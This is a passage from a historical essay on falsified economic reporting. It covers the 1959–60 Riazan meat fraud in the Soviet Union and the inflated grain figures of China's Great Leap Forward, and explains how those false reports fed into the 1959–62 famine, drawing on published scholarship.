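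Harrison classifies 23 of the 88 proven frauds in the party control commission's files as buy-backs, carousels or similar joint schemes. All but one of the 23 took place in agriculture. They involved more than 12 people on average, compared with five or fewer for other kinds of fraud. The investigators recorded no figures for private profit from these schemes, and Harrison thinks the organisers mainly wanted to protect their careers and their teams' reputations.

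### Why so many people took part

Historians have usually attributed the Riazan fraud to fear of powerful leaders or to the enthusiasm of the time. There is good evidence for fear. When the region's chief accountant for the finance ministry raised the question of deception, Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window. Officials joked that if the region missed its target, its leaders would hang from hooks in Larionov's ceiling.

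One district leader described how Larionov won agreement to the third plan in October 1959. Larionov first tried to persuade two loyal district leaders, then called in the rest and began by asking one of the two whether he would fulfil the plan. That man promised he would, another district leader said the same, and the others followed without anyone asking how they would do it.

Khrushchev's ambitions also mattered. His Seven-Year Plan, launched in 1959, set extremely high targets, and he was promising that the country would soon reach communism. But neither fear nor enthusiasm easily explains why hundreds of people forged receipts that could have ended their careers, or why so few of them talked.

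Gorlizki argues that Larionov could count on district party leaders because of relationships he had built with them over more than a decade. Gorlizki defines trust as a reasoned expectation that someone will cooperate even when that person could do better by backing out. Faking a meat delivery required farm managers, accountants, shop staff and procurement officials to tell the same story, and Larionov had to rely on the district party leader to keep them cooperating.

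The fictitious deliveries were largest in districts whose leaders were closest to Larionov. Five of these districts accounted for 6,343 of the 16,800 tons. In Sasovo, the worst of them, 2,129 of the 10,090 tons reported were fictitious. Its leader, Nikolai Kabanov, had worked with Larionov for years. When a statistical inspector found irregularities there, Kabanov told Larionov, who had the inspector dismissed.

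Larionov also looked after his allies in the districts. Gorlizki identifies 18 district leaders as his allies in 1956, and 15 of them still had their posts in May 1960. In January 1959 Larionov boasted that no party official under him had received a reprimand in five years. Many of these officials had already helped one another falsify milk figures, so by 1959 they had experience of cheating together and secrets to keep.

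Local officials protected Larionov in return. After Evtiukhin sent his letters, the leader of Skopin district called a meeting of 43 people, where 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin as a drunkard and demanded his expulsion from the party. More than 60 local figures signed a statement calling him a slanderer, and he backed down. In September 1960, after Moscow had decided to remove Larionov, seven party officials met secretly in a wood outside the city to plan an appeal on his behalf. By then they had little to gain from supporting him, and they eventually decided not to go to Moscow.

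To test the argument, Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, a farming region northeast of Moscow that was competing for the same honours. Kirov's party leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was at least as harsh as Larionov, but he kept dismissing his subordinates. The region had 42 districts, and he replaced 40 district party leaders in 1954 and 1955 and another 42 between 1956 and 1959.

| 1959, tons of meat | Riazan | Kirov |
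|---|---|---|
| Total reported | 150,000 | about 97,000 |
| Bought in | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| Counted but left on farms | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Delivered only on paper | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

Buying in meat was legal and carried little risk, and Kirov did almost as much of it as Riazan. But Kirov's officials did far less that could get them into serious trouble. If fear had been the main cause, Kirov should have had at least as much fraud as Riazan. People in Kirov were also more willing to complain. In 1960 the Central Committee received 5,281 complaints from the region, many about Pcheliakov.

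Two regions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Riazan's officials had promised Khrushchev a particular total, so they had an enormous gap to fill, and Larionov had strong protectors in Moscow. Kirov came under similar pressure in 1960, when Pcheliakov raised its pledge to 180,000 tons, but its officials still faked at most 895 tons in the first half of that year. This supports Gorlizki's argument, although Riazan's officials had taken their most desperate measures at the end of a year, in the last months of 1959.

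Gorlizki also acknowledges that direct evidence of trust is scarce, so he infers it largely from how people behaved. Fear explains fairly well why district leaders publicly agreed to impossible pledges, but long relationships better explain why some of them then invented deliveries and kept the fraud secret.

### When other regions made the same promise

Riazan could buy meat to count towards its target only while other regions had some to spare. Suppose two regions each produce 60,000 tons. If one pledges 100,000, it can meet the pledge by buying 40,000 from the other, which is left with 20,000. If both pledge 100,000, they need 200,000 tons but have only 120,000. Trade between them can't make up the missing 80,000 tons, so they can report meeting both pledges only by falsifying their output.

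Pcheliakov later said that he had found it hard to hold back when Kostroma and Tula were promising three times their plans and Gorkii 2.6 times. Harrison compares the campaign to a financial bubble, in which officials accepted one another's promises although there was too little meat to fulfil them.

Riazan's report also made honest results look bad. Tula had pledged to double its meat deliveries in 1959. Kometchikov found that it sold the state 32 percent more than in 1958, which was only 73 percent of its pledge. In January 1960 its party leader told local officials that they had fallen seriously behind Riazan, although conditions in Tula were no worse. Tula's leaders then pledged to fulfill three annual plans in 1960, trying to match a result that Riazan had never achieved.

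Riazan itself could not repeat the scheme in 1960, because it had slaughtered many of the young animals it needed for that year and part of the meat it delivered had to cover what it owed for 1959. Aristov put total deliveries for 1959 and the first eleven months of 1960 at 168,000 tons at most, including meat bought elsewhere, compared with the 350,000 tons Larionov had pledged for the two years.

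The farms had paid for much of this with borrowed money. Harrison quotes figures collected by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk. On 1 October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350.2 million. They expected income of 491 million roubles that year, against 1,040 million in expenses and debt repayments. Many could not pay their members, who stopped coming to work.

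### Exposure and the decrees of May 1961

Moscow had received good evidence of the fraud much earlier. In the spring of 1959, agriculture ministry inspectors found deception on 11 state farms in Riazan. Other inspectors noticed that the meat plant had issued very many receipts in one day. They took one to the farm named on it, where the chairman said he had delivered no meat and did not know where the receipt came from. Larionov's deputies travelled to Moscow whenever an inspection seemed likely, and the inspections stopped.

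The Central Committee also sent complaints about Riazan back to Riazan's own party committee for checking. Aristov recalled that about 60 people from one district, including its party secretaries and farm chairmen, had signed a letter denying a complaint. He asked how anyone could have disbelieved so many comrades. But the signers all depended on the same local leadership, so their signatures were not independent evidence.

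By the summer of 1960 Larionov could no longer suppress the reports of fraud. Harrison emphasises that the meat celebrated during the campaign was not reaching Soviet tables. Even if inspectors went home and complainants withdrew their letters, more receipts could not fill the empty shops. According to Gorlizki, the pressure for an investigation came mainly from outside the region.

Gorlizki dates Larionov's suicide to 22 September 1960, on the eve of his dismissal, and Kometchikov agrees that he killed himself after learning that he would lose his post. Harrison writes that he shot himself, but mentions it after the public scandal of January 1961. The September date is much more likely, because *Pravda* published his obituary on 24 September. The obituary attributed his death to a serious illness, but later archival studies support suicide.

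After Larionov's death, Khrushchev wrote to the party leadership about the affair, and a commission went to Riazan. In January 1961 the party expelled several of the region's leaders, but the authorities prosecuted nobody there. Aristov told the committee that those expelled could earn their way back through honest work. He soon lost his post in Moscow, and investigations elsewhere led to the largest removal of regional party leaders since Stalin's death.

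The Central Committee's letter of 19 May 1961 described cases of false reporting from across the country. Officials in Omsk had counted the same grain as both a delivery to the state and seed for the next sowing, and then needed a seed loan. Officials in Pavlodar, in Kazakhstan, had reported more than 24 million poods (nearly 400,000 tons) of nonexistent grain over three years. Tajikistan's leaders had added 28,700 tons of cotton to the reports in 1958, 37,100 in 1959 and 55,600 in 1960. When Moscow asked about it, they appointed a commission for show and replied that they were dealing with the problem.

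The Central Committee criticised statisticians for checking reports poorly and sometimes giving way to local interests. It also blamed banks, prosecutors and courts, and admitted that officials had ignored warnings or punished the people who sent them. It ordered party organisations to stop forwarding complaints to the people they accused. But it left much of the checking to regional party committees, whose leaders had organised some of the largest frauds. It also still called for a sharp increase in farm sales to the state.

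On 24 May, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, the country's formal head of state, made falsifying plan reports punishable by up to three years in prison, according to the reference article *Приписки*. This was much milder than the ten-year terms and death sentences of 1946–47. A separate decree by the party and government tightened checks on plan reports, and in July the KGB adopted measures to enforce it under *Order No. 0125 of the Chairman of the State Security Committee* (1961).

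Khrushchev had publicly vouched for Larionov as a serious man who would never make an unrealistic promise. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced him as party leader, told him the Riazan affair was his fault.

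## How China's 1958 grain figures were inflated

In November 1957, Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States within fifteen years. Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, responded in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in the same time. The next year he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialise the country and bring communism to the countryside. In December 1958 the party announced that China had harvested about 375 million tons of grain, twice as much as the year before, but the later official figure is 200 million.

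### Why officials stopped being cautious

Some of Mao's colleagues had wanted to move more slowly. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao attacked Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, a senior economic planner, at a series of conferences in 1958 until both confessed to being too conservative. Pan Fusheng, the party leader of Henan province, lost his post because of his caution. Ke Qingshi, who strongly supported Mao, joined the Politburo.

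Local officials already knew what could happen to critics. In 1957 the party had labelled at least half a million people "rightists", ruining their careers and sending many to labour camps, according to an article published by the Association for Asian Studies. Anyone who questioned a harvest target in 1958 risked the same label, so it was much safer to show enthusiasm. Wu Zhipu made Henan the national model for the campaign. Even after two million people had starved there, the leadership only transferred him to another province, according to an editorial note in the journal *Twenty-First Century*.

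The quotas were also far too high. The party's long-term programme called for yields of 400 to 800 jin per mu (3 to 6 tons per hectare) by 1967, depending on the region. The actual average in 1958 was about 1.6 tons per hectare. Luo Pinghan (2006), in *Several Problems Concerning Grain Production and Sales*, recounts how provinces nevertheless promised to reach these yields years early. From 1958 the central authorities also gave most counties their own yield targets. Liu and Zhou, in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (2019), considered all of these targets unrealistically high.

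Mao encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete with one another. *Comment les « spoutniks » sont montés au ciel* (Lu, 2007) describes how this pressure reached the counties of Yunnan, a southwestern province. In a telephone conference on 6 June 1958, provincial officials ordered the counties to root out "white flags", meaning people they considered backward, including anyone who hesitated or had doubts. An official labelled a white flag could be criticised or dismissed. On 19 June the province demanded "sputniks", or record harvests, named after the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the previous autumn.

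In August, Chuxiong prefecture, one level below the province, told its counties to learn from one that had reported 100,000 jin of maize per mu, or 750 tons per hectare. In September it warned that it would pull up white flags in the government and party committee of any county that fell behind.

Chinese officials in 1958 had to beat whatever their neighbours had just claimed, so their claims had no obvious limit. The ratchet effect had discouraged Soviet factory directors from claiming much more than 100 percent of the plan, because a huge claim might bring a higher quota the following year. Chinese officials faced the same risk, but they could lose their jobs within weeks for a modest claim.

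In *Is Lying Contagious?*, Xu and Tian (2020) treat exaggeration as a way for local officials to show loyalty to their superiors. They used newspaper archives to trace when each county began exaggerating, and found that the practice spread mainly through a combination of geographic and political closeness.

The pressure was greatest at the lowest level, on the people who had to organise the farming. In one township in Hubei, officials summoned about 150 cooperative directors and local party secretaries and asked who would grow a sweet potato weighing 10,000 jin, or five tons. Nobody dared to volunteer or object. According to Lu, the meeting began at six in the morning and continued without food or rest until five the next morning, when a party secretary named Zhang volunteered. He planned to drain the village reservoir, fill it with fertiliser and plant a single sweet potato in it. The villagers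 needed the water for their rice, so they begged his father and two uncles to intervene, and the three men talked him out of it. Lu found few other cases in which villagers stopped such a project.

### The sputnik harvests

On 8 June 1958 the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, reported that a cooperative in Henan had harvested 2,105 jin of wheat per mu from a five-mu plot. (Fan and colleagues give the yield as 2,015, probably a misprint.) The cooperative was named Satellite, and the headline, which Cao (2025) cites in *Satellite as method*, described it as riding a satellite. Four days later the same cooperative claimed 3,530 jin, and other places soon claimed higher yields.

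| Date in 1958 | Crop | Province | Claimed yield (jin per mu) | Tons per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Wheat | Henan | 2,105 | 15.8 |
| 12 June | Wheat | Henan | 3,530 | 26.5 |
| 30 June | Wheat | Hebei | 5,103 | 38.3 |
| 7 July | Wheat | Henan | 7,320 | 54.9 |
| 22 September | Wheat | Qinghai | 8,586 | 64.4 |
| 12 July | Rice | Fujian | 3,275 | 24.6 |
| 31 July | Rice | Hubei | 10,591 | 79.4 |
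| 13 August | Rice | Hubei | 36,957 | 277 |
| 5 September | Rice | Guangdong | 60,437 | 453 |
| 18 September | Rice | Guangxi | 130,435 | 978 |

According to Luo Pinghan's figures, Chinese farms actually averaged about 0.9 tons of wheat and 2.6 tons of rice per hectare in 1958. The first sputnik claim was therefore about 18 times the national average for wheat and well above the world record of the time, 1,497 jin per mu. The last rice claim would have required almost 98 kilograms of rice on every square metre. Lu notes that China set a world record for rice of 2,393 jin per mu in 2001, using a modern hybrid.

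Farmers could see the claims were absurd. When the director of a Hubei cooperative promised 1,100 jin of rice per mu, locals joked that nobody had heard of even 1,000 jin under any dynasty since the Tang, more than a thousand years earlier.

### How officials staged the show fields

The usual method was to dig up rice that was almost ripe and crowd it into one field shortly before the harvest. For the Guangxi record, farmers moved the plants from 18 mu onto slightly more than one mu. That rice yielded an average of 685 jin per mu, so the crowded field could supply only about 13,000 jin. The organisers reweighed the same grain until the total reached 130,000 jin.

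Some officials falsified figures without moving any plants. In *躍進型「統計」體制的形成及其後果* (2000), a history of Chinese statistics during the Great Leap, Zhao Shengzhong describes a county in Shandong that calculated a yield of 30,000 jin per mu by multiplying the number of plants in a densely sown field by an assumed yield per plant. Pingjiang county in Hunan swapped its figures for 1957 and 1958, so that the better 1957 harvest appeared to be from 1958.

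The crowded fields impressed visitors. In Macheng, the Hubei county with the August record, reporters wrote that an egg could roll across the top of the rice without sinking, and a photographer showed four children standing on it. In his memoir *全民大煉鋼鐵* (2010), Cai Mingliang, a retired official from Jiangxi, recalls similar stories from organised visits to a county in his province. He and his colleagues, who hoped for 1,000 jin per mu after a good season, could hardly believe these stories. He explains that the organisers there had also moved the plants from several mu onto one.

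The rice in these fields was real, so a visitor could not have exposed the fraud by counting the plants, just as checking the butter would not have exposed a Soviet carousel. The visitor would have had to see the empty fields nearby or to have come a few weeks earlier.

The show fields added very little to the national total. Most sputniks came from small plots, and even the Guangxi record was only about 65 tons per mu. But these records made a county's claim to have doubled the yield of its ordinary fields seem modest. Once a county applied an exaggerated yield to all its land, the false output could reach hundreds of thousands of tons.

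### From the village to the province

Zhao describes a reporting network in Hebei that other provinces copied. Harvest figures started with the person who recorded villagers' work, then passed to the cooperative's clerk, the township secretary and the county's statistical section, with party committees in charge. In late summer and autumn, the government merged the cooperatives into much larger people's communes, which contained production teams. After that, figures went from team to commune, county, prefecture and province before reaching Beijing.

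Officials at each level wanted to compare well with their neighbours, so even a small addition at every stage could produce a very large error. As an illustration, suppose that the country harvests 200 million tons and that officials at each of the five levels add 13.4 percent to the figure they receive:

- team: 200 × 1.134 = 226.8 million tons
- commune: 257.2 million
- county: 291.7 million
- prefecture: 330.7 million
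- province: 375.1 million

The general formula is

reported output = real output × (1 + a)ⁿ

where *a* is the share that each level adds and *n* is the number of levels. In this example the final figure is 87.5 percent too high, although nobody added more than 13.4 percent. The provincial officials add 44 million tons and the teams only 27 million, because the provinces take their percentage from a figure that others have already inflated.

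The real additions were much less even. Fan and colleagues compile what 22 provinces reported to the centre for 1958 and compare it with later figures for the actual harvests. These are some of them:

| Province | Reported (million tons) | Real (million tons) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Gansu | 10.0 | 3.4 | 195% |
| Guangdong | 30.0 | 10.3 | 192% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
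| Hebei | 22.5 | 8.4 | 169% |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154% |
| Hubei | 22.5 | 9.9 | 128% |
| Jiangsu | 22.5 | 11.1 | 103% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jiangxi | 10.0 | 6.6 | 51% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

All 22 provinces overstated their harvests, and half reported at least twice the real amount. Jilin was the most accurate. Fan and colleagues point out that Jilin's strength was heavy industry, so its leaders had less reason to compete over grain.

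Many of the figures are suspiciously round. Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu all reported exactly 22.5 million tons, or 45 billion jin, although their real harvests differed by almost a third. Sichuan and Hunan both reported 90 billion jin, and Shandong reported 100 billion. Officials would be very unlikely to get these totals by weighing the grain or even estimating it field by field. The figures look more like targets that the provinces reported as met.

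### Tan Zhenlin's discount

Leaders in Beijing knew that some of the reports were exaggerated and tried to correct them. On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, and his colleague Liao Luyan sent the party's Central Committee an estimate based on four regional conferences. According to their report, which Luo Pinghan quotes, the provinces expected a total harvest of 425 million tons after cutting the figures from prefectures and counties, generally by 10 to 30 percent. Tan and Liao considered 425 million "fairly reliable". To be safe, they guaranteed at least 375 million and recommended publishing that figure.

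The Central Committee circulated their report on 7 December, and the *People's Daily* published the figure of 375 million on 18 December. This supposedly cautious minimum was higher than the figure of just over 350 million that the state news agency had claimed at the end of September.

The provincial cuts imply that prefectures and counties had originally reported about 470 to 610 million tons. The centre would have needed to cut those figures by 58 to 67 percent to reach the real harvest. Tan and Liao accepted the much smaller provincial cuts and took off another 12 percent. They had no independent measurement of the harvest to base the discount on, so they subtracted what seemed reasonable from the false figures.

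Like Soviet leaders in the 1930s, they also believed that some localities were hiding grain, which made a larger cut seem less justified. There were also limits on what they could conclude. In their report, they insisted that the party must affirm the doubling of the harvest and not let a few cases of exaggeration cast doubt on it. Mao took a similar position that month. Zhao describes Mao telling a party conference in Wuchang to be honest about figures, but also saying that refusing to believe the false ones at all would be "opportunism".

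Even with the right overall size, a uniform discount would have produced inaccurate figures for individual provinces. The 22 provinces together reported about 417 million tons but harvested about 186 million, so the centre would have needed to cut their total by roughly 55 percent. Cutting every province's figure by that much would have credited Jilin with 2.7 million tons, about half its real harvest, and Shandong with 22.5 million, nearly twice its real harvest. A uniform discount punishes the officials who exaggerate least. It also gives all officials a reason to exaggerate more the next time, since those who expect the centre to halve their figure can double it first.

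### What had happened to the checks

In the early 1950s China copied the Soviet statistical system, in which local statisticians answered mainly to the national bureau, and this gave them some independence. Zhao mentions a county in Hebei where the party committee asked the statistical section to survey the backgrounds of cooperative members. The statisticians refused, and the committee had to get the information from the police.

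In March 1958 Mao criticised the existing statistical system as rigid and foreign. Over the next few months the national bureau told local statisticians to spend 90 percent of their time on work for local authorities. Party committees, whose officials' careers depended on the harvest, could discard methods they did not like and had to approve the figures before statisticians sent them to higher levels.

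Xue Muqiao, the head of the national bureau, had at first resisted some of these changes. In February he argued that statisticians should not issue new forms for every political campaign. By June he was telling them that they worked for others and should ask those people which figures and methods of calculation they wanted. In August the heads of five or six provincial bureaus complained to him that their party committees had ordered them to submit false accounts and would punish them if they refused.

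Xue, the country's chief statistician, told provincial directors to report whatever farm statistics would please their provincial leaders, but to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them later. Fan and colleagues cite this advice from Xue's memoirs, published in 1996. He may have wanted to show that he had tried to preserve the truth, but it is still a remarkable admission for someone in his position. His advice protected his subordinates and may have saved some accurate records, but the central government could not use them until someone there doubted the official figures enough to ask.

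The party made up for the loss of independence by using more people. By September 1958 Hebei alone had more than 300,000 full-time and part-time statistical workers, and about 16 million people took part in the national survey of the 1959 autumn harvest. Officials often expected them to finish a survey in a single day. But they all worked under the same local party committees.

Officials who reported accurately were punished. In Zhenyuan county, Gansu, the county head, Xu Guohe, and his deputy, Zhang Wanshou, truthfully reported a serious grain shortage. The authorities accused them of leading a counter-revolutionary clique and arrested 1,503 people, 333 of whom later died in prison. Cooperative officials collected the original figures, and between July and September the authorities also removed more than 870 of them as "white flags". Lu found that honest reports in Linzhang county, Hebei,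 led to the arrest of every official in four villages in one night.

National leaders toured the countryside, but the local officials they were supposed to be checking usually arranged the visits. When Mao went to see the harvest, local officials transplanted crops along his route to make the fields look denser.

Grain prices could not show that the reported harvests were inflated, because the state had closed the private grain markets in 1953, made itself the only legal buyer and seller, and fixed the price.

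The press publicised the claims instead of questioning them. Between June and mid-November, the *People's Daily* and the state news agency reported more than 39 "farming sputniks" (claims of record harvests), so every county could see the figure it had to beat. In July, the *People's Daily* claimed that China had overtaken the United States in wheat production. In October, Peking Review (1958), the government's English-language weekly, declared that China's experience had disproved the law of diminishing returns, the principle that each additional amount of labour or fertiliser eventually adds less to the harvest.

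Local governments also produced their own records of success. Liang Zhiyuan recalls in *亳县农业"卫星"经验汇集官修记* that his county in Anhui published a book on its high-yield harvests in 1958 and sent it to superiors and subordinates. Liang worked in the county government's office and helped review the manuscript. That autumn, the province and prefecture were demanding sputniks for every kind of crop.

The central government still had some evidence it could have used to question the figures. Luo Pinghan cites a report of 4 October 1958 in which the food ministry told the leadership that state grain stocks were 3.4 million tons lower than a year earlier, during what was supposedly the largest harvest in history. Foreign journalists noticed a similar contradiction. Time reported that the government had cut grain rations in the cities while announcing a harvest of 375 million tons. The Evening Star had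 raised similar doubts about Soviet bread rationing in 1934.

In August 1959 the government admitted that it had greatly exaggerated the results for 1958, and it lowered its targets for 1959. But that autumn, according to Time's *Red China* (1959), Chinese statisticians announced that the country had already exceeded the new targets.

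## From false harvest figures to famine, 1959–1962

By the end of 1958 Mao and his colleagues believed that China had more grain than it could use, and worried about what to do with the surplus. Over the next year the state took more grain from the villages, exported a record amount, planted less and kept moving farm workers into industry. The real harvest fell by 15 percent in 1959 and by almost 16 percent in 1960. The famine that followed killed at least 15 million people, and probably many more.

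### How the reports became decisions

Yang Jisheng (2008), in *大躍進中的糧食問題*, explains that even before the Great Leap, the state took grain from peasants through a tax in grain and compulsory sales of what it called surplus grain, leaving them rations that were too small.

From 1955 to 1957 officials based each quota on the normal yield of the land and fixed it for three years. According to Fan and colleagues, officials began in 1958 to base quotas on the harvest they expected in the coming year. After that, an exaggerated forecast led directly to a higher quota.

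Suppose that a village harvests 100 tons and the state takes 30 percent, which leaves 70 tons. If local officials report a harvest of 200 tons, the state asks for 60 and the village keeps 40. In general,

share kept = 1 − r × (1 + m)

where *r* is the share of the reported harvest that the state takes and *m* is the overstatement. With a 30 percent levy, the quota exceeds the whole harvest once officials report more than three and a third times the real amount. Shandong reported about four times its real harvest for 1958, so a levy of 30 percent on the reported figure would have come to 15 million tons, when the province had grown only 12.3 million.

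The table combines the national harvest and procurement figures that Bernstein compiled in *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* (1984) with trade figures from Fan and colleagues.

| Year | Harvest (million tons) | Procurement (million tons) | Procurement as a share of the harvest | Net exports (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195.1 | 46.0 | 28.4% | 1.9 |
| 1958 | 200.0 | 51.8 | 31.2% | 2.7 |
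| 1959 | 170.0 | about 64 | 45.4% | 4.2 |
| 1960 | 143.5 | 46.5 | 39.1% | 2.7 |
| 1961 | 147.5 | 36.6 | 29.1% | −4.5 |
| 1962 | 160.0 | 32.4 | 24.4% | −3.9 |

The harvest figures are for unhusked grain and the procurement figures are for processed "trade grain", so the shares allow for the weight lost in processing. The procurement figures also include grain that the state sold back to villages.

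The reported national harvest for 1959 was 59 percent too high, according to a figure from the sociologist Andrew Walder that He and Wu (2025) cite in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*. The state seems to have taken an ordinary share of this inflated total. It procured 45.4 percent of the real harvest, which was only 28.6 percent of the reported one, almost exactly the share it had taken in 1957.

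By the same calculation, the state collected about 17 percent of the enormous harvest reported for 1958, far below its usual share. It took only slightly more of the real harvest than usual. The false reports did far more damage in 1959.

The state sold some of this grain back, but not enough. Two Chinese economists whom Bernstein quotes calculated that the state normally kept 15 to 20 percent of the harvest after these sales, but more than 28 percent in 1959. The difference between 20 and 28 percent was about 14 million tons of unhusked grain, enough to feed more than 50 million people for a year at the average 1957 ration.

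*Food and Entitlement* (Li Longhu, 2011) describes how this happened in one district of Guizhou, in southwest China. Officials overestimated the district's output and used the estimate to set a high level of procurement for five years, so they took too much grain when the harvest fell. They sold a lot of grain back to the villages, but so much had already left the district that its stocks could not meet the need.

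When officials could not find the grain they had reported, many accused farmers of hiding it. They ransacked homes, detained and interrogated heads of households and withheld rations, according to He and Wu. Some peasants probably did hide grain, as Soviet peasants had in the 1930s. But finding no grain in a village could mean either that there was none or that the villagers had hidden it well, and officials could safely report only the second.

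### Less land, fewer farmers and more exports

Mao also concluded from the supposed surplus that China could plant less grain. In 1958 he proposed reducing the area sown with grain to rest the soil, and officials did so the next year. The area fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 128 million in 1958 and 116 million in 1959.

In 1959 the planted area was cut by 12 million hectares, or about 9 percent, while the average yield per hectare fell by about 6 percent. At that year's average yield, the lost area would have produced nearly 18 million tons, more than half of the fall in the harvest. The actual loss from the cut was probably smaller, since farmers usually stop planting their worst land first.

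Many of the people who would have brought in the crops had also left for industry. About 41 million workers, or 21 percent of the agricultural labour force, left farming between 1957 and 1958. About 17 million of them went into rural iron, steel and other heavy industry, and 16 million moved to the cities. Another 23 million rural workers moved to the cities in 1959 and 1960, as the harvest collapsed. The state had to feed these migrants from the grain it procured, so each move to the cities reduced the supply of grain and increased the demand for it.

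An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China’s Great Leap*, argue that taking too much grain one year reduced the next year's harvest because it left peasants too weak from hunger to work properly.

China's net grain exports reached 4.2 million tons in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Chinese propagandists later blamed the exports on the need to repay debts to the Soviet Union, but Fan and colleagues point out that pressure to repay appeared only after 1961. World grain prices had not risen enough to explain the sales either.

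The exports came to only about 6 percent of procurement that year, so they explain much less of the hunger than procurement does. They are more useful as evidence of what the leadership believed, though a government desperate for foreign machinery might export food even if it knew of a shortage. The reduction in sown area is stronger evidence, because leaders who knew that grain was running out would have had no reason to plant less of it.

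### How many people died

No one counted the famine deaths reliably at the time. Demographers estimate them by comparing death rates during the famine with a normal rate:

excess deaths = population × (death rate − normal death rate)

In 1981 the economist Sun Yefang revealed that the official death rate had risen from 10.8 per thousand in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960. For a population of 650 million, that means about 9.5 million excess deaths in 1960. Bernstein did the same calculation with official rates for the whole period and arrived at roughly 15 million.

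Estimates of the famine's death rate depend heavily on how many deaths local officials recorded. The demographer John Aird thought the recorded rate for 1957 was suspiciously low for a poor country, and he suspected that the upheaval of the Great Leap had disrupted the population registers. In three of his four models, the death rate at the height of the famine was far above the official 25.4 per thousand. In the most optimistic model, it reached only 22.2, compared with 18 in 1957.

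Fan and colleagues calculate 4.1 million excess deaths in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. They cite estimates of 16 to 30 million for the whole famine, and He and Wu put the toll at more than 30 million. The historian Frank Dikötter, who used Chinese party archives and counts deaths from 1958 to 1962, estimates at least 45 million.

Some places suffered far more than others. According to Fan Ziying's *关于大饥荒研究中的几个问题* (2010), the official death rate in Anhui province rose from 9.1 per thousand in 1957 to 68.6 in 1960. In Shanghai it was 6.9 in 1960, about the same as in a normal year.

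### Who knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues argue that the central government did not respond until 1961 because false reports had hidden the famine from it. They could not directly check what Mao or provincial leaders believed in 1959, so they tried to infer it from what each level of government did with its grain.

The centre decided how much grain each province had to send to other provinces or abroad. Under rules introduced in 1958, the provinces decided how much of the remaining grain to sell back to their own villages. If provincial leaders knew about the famine and the centre did not, harder-hit provinces should have sold more grain back to villages, while the centre should have kept taking grain from them as before.

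The test uses figures for 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966. In simplified form, the model is

grain flow = a + b(year) × famine severity + controls

The grain flow is either the amount a province sent out or the amount it sold back, relative to its 1955–57 average. The effect of famine severity, *b*, can vary by year. The controls include population, its urban share, procurement, rainfall and lasting differences between provinces. Fan and colleagues measure severity in four ways: the fall in grain output, official death rates, the number of survivors born in each year, and child deaths reported in a 1988 survey of women.

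The following results are for each 100 tons by which a province's grain harvest fell below its 1955–57 average. They control for the share of party members in each province, a rough measure of its radicalism.

| Year | Change in grain sent out (tons) | Change in grain sold back to villages (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −26 | +23 |
| 1956 | −32 | +31 |
| 1958 | −3 (not significant) | +15 |
| 1959 | +7 (weakly significant) | +15 |
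| 1960 | −3 (not significant) | +11 |
| 1961 | −11 | +5 |
| 1962 | −17 | +1 (not significant) |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods damaged the harvest, the central government took much less grain from the provinces that had losses. In 1959 it took slightly more from provinces with losses, and it began to take less only in 1961. Sales of grain back to villages rose with the losses throughout 1958–61. Grain stocks fell further in the provinces with larger losses, which suggests that local officials were using stored grain to feed people.

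The other measures of severity give broadly similar but less consistent results for 1959–61. For example, when Fan and colleagues include all the controls, official death rates have no statistically significant link with sales back to villages in 1959, and child deaths have none in 1960. Provinces with more child deaths did not send out significantly less grain until 1962. Child deaths and birth cohort size are both still strongly linked with sales back to villages in 1959.

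Fan and colleagues can conclude from this that the centre was ignorant only by assuming that it could have moved grain to the provinces in need and would have done so if it had known. The first assumption seems reasonable, since the centre had moved grain after the floods and the state's granaries held 16.5 million tons in 1960. The second is much more doubtful, because the centre could blame floods on the weather but could hardly blame a famine on anything except its own policies. The transfer figures could look the same if Mao knew about the famine and refused to change course.

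The provincial figures may also have another explanation. A province that had taken too much grain from its villages might have had to return more of it to keep the farms running. Controlling for procurement should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Provinces with more deaths also tended to send out more grain in 1959, perhaps partly because sending the grain away caused the deaths.

Zhou Feizhou's *“三年自然灾害”时期我国省级政府对灾荒的反应和救助研究* questions how clearly the central and provincial governments divided these decisions. Zhou found that leaders of badly affected provinces resold a great deal of grain within their provinces while also sending grain to "help" other provinces. The resold grain often reached the victims too late. If provincial leaders had a say in the transfers to other provinces, those transfers reflect more than what the centre knew.

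Officials' need to hide false harvest reports may explain why provinces did not do more to relieve the famine. Li Xiannian, the vice-premier in charge of economic planning, later recalled that local officials commonly took grain from state granaries without telling the central government. An official who had reported a record harvest could release a little grain secretly, but asking Beijing for a large amount would have revealed that the report was false.

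Princeton's economics department lists Fan and colleagues' study as a working paper, and it seems never to have appeared in a journal. The 2016 draft contains several mistakes. It dates one jump in grain imports to 1962, although its own table shows the jump in 1961. It also states that grain sold back to villages was more than 40 percent of the annual harvest, which is impossible for normal years, when total procurement was only about 30 percent. These mistakes do not affect the regressions, but they are a reason to check the draft's figures before relying on them.

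### Fixed quotas, ambitious officials and lost harvests

The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of Famine in China*, put more weight on inflexible procurement. They point out that, surprisingly, rural death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person. They also calculate that average rural food supplies should have been enough to prevent a severe famine, so the state must have distributed the grain badly.

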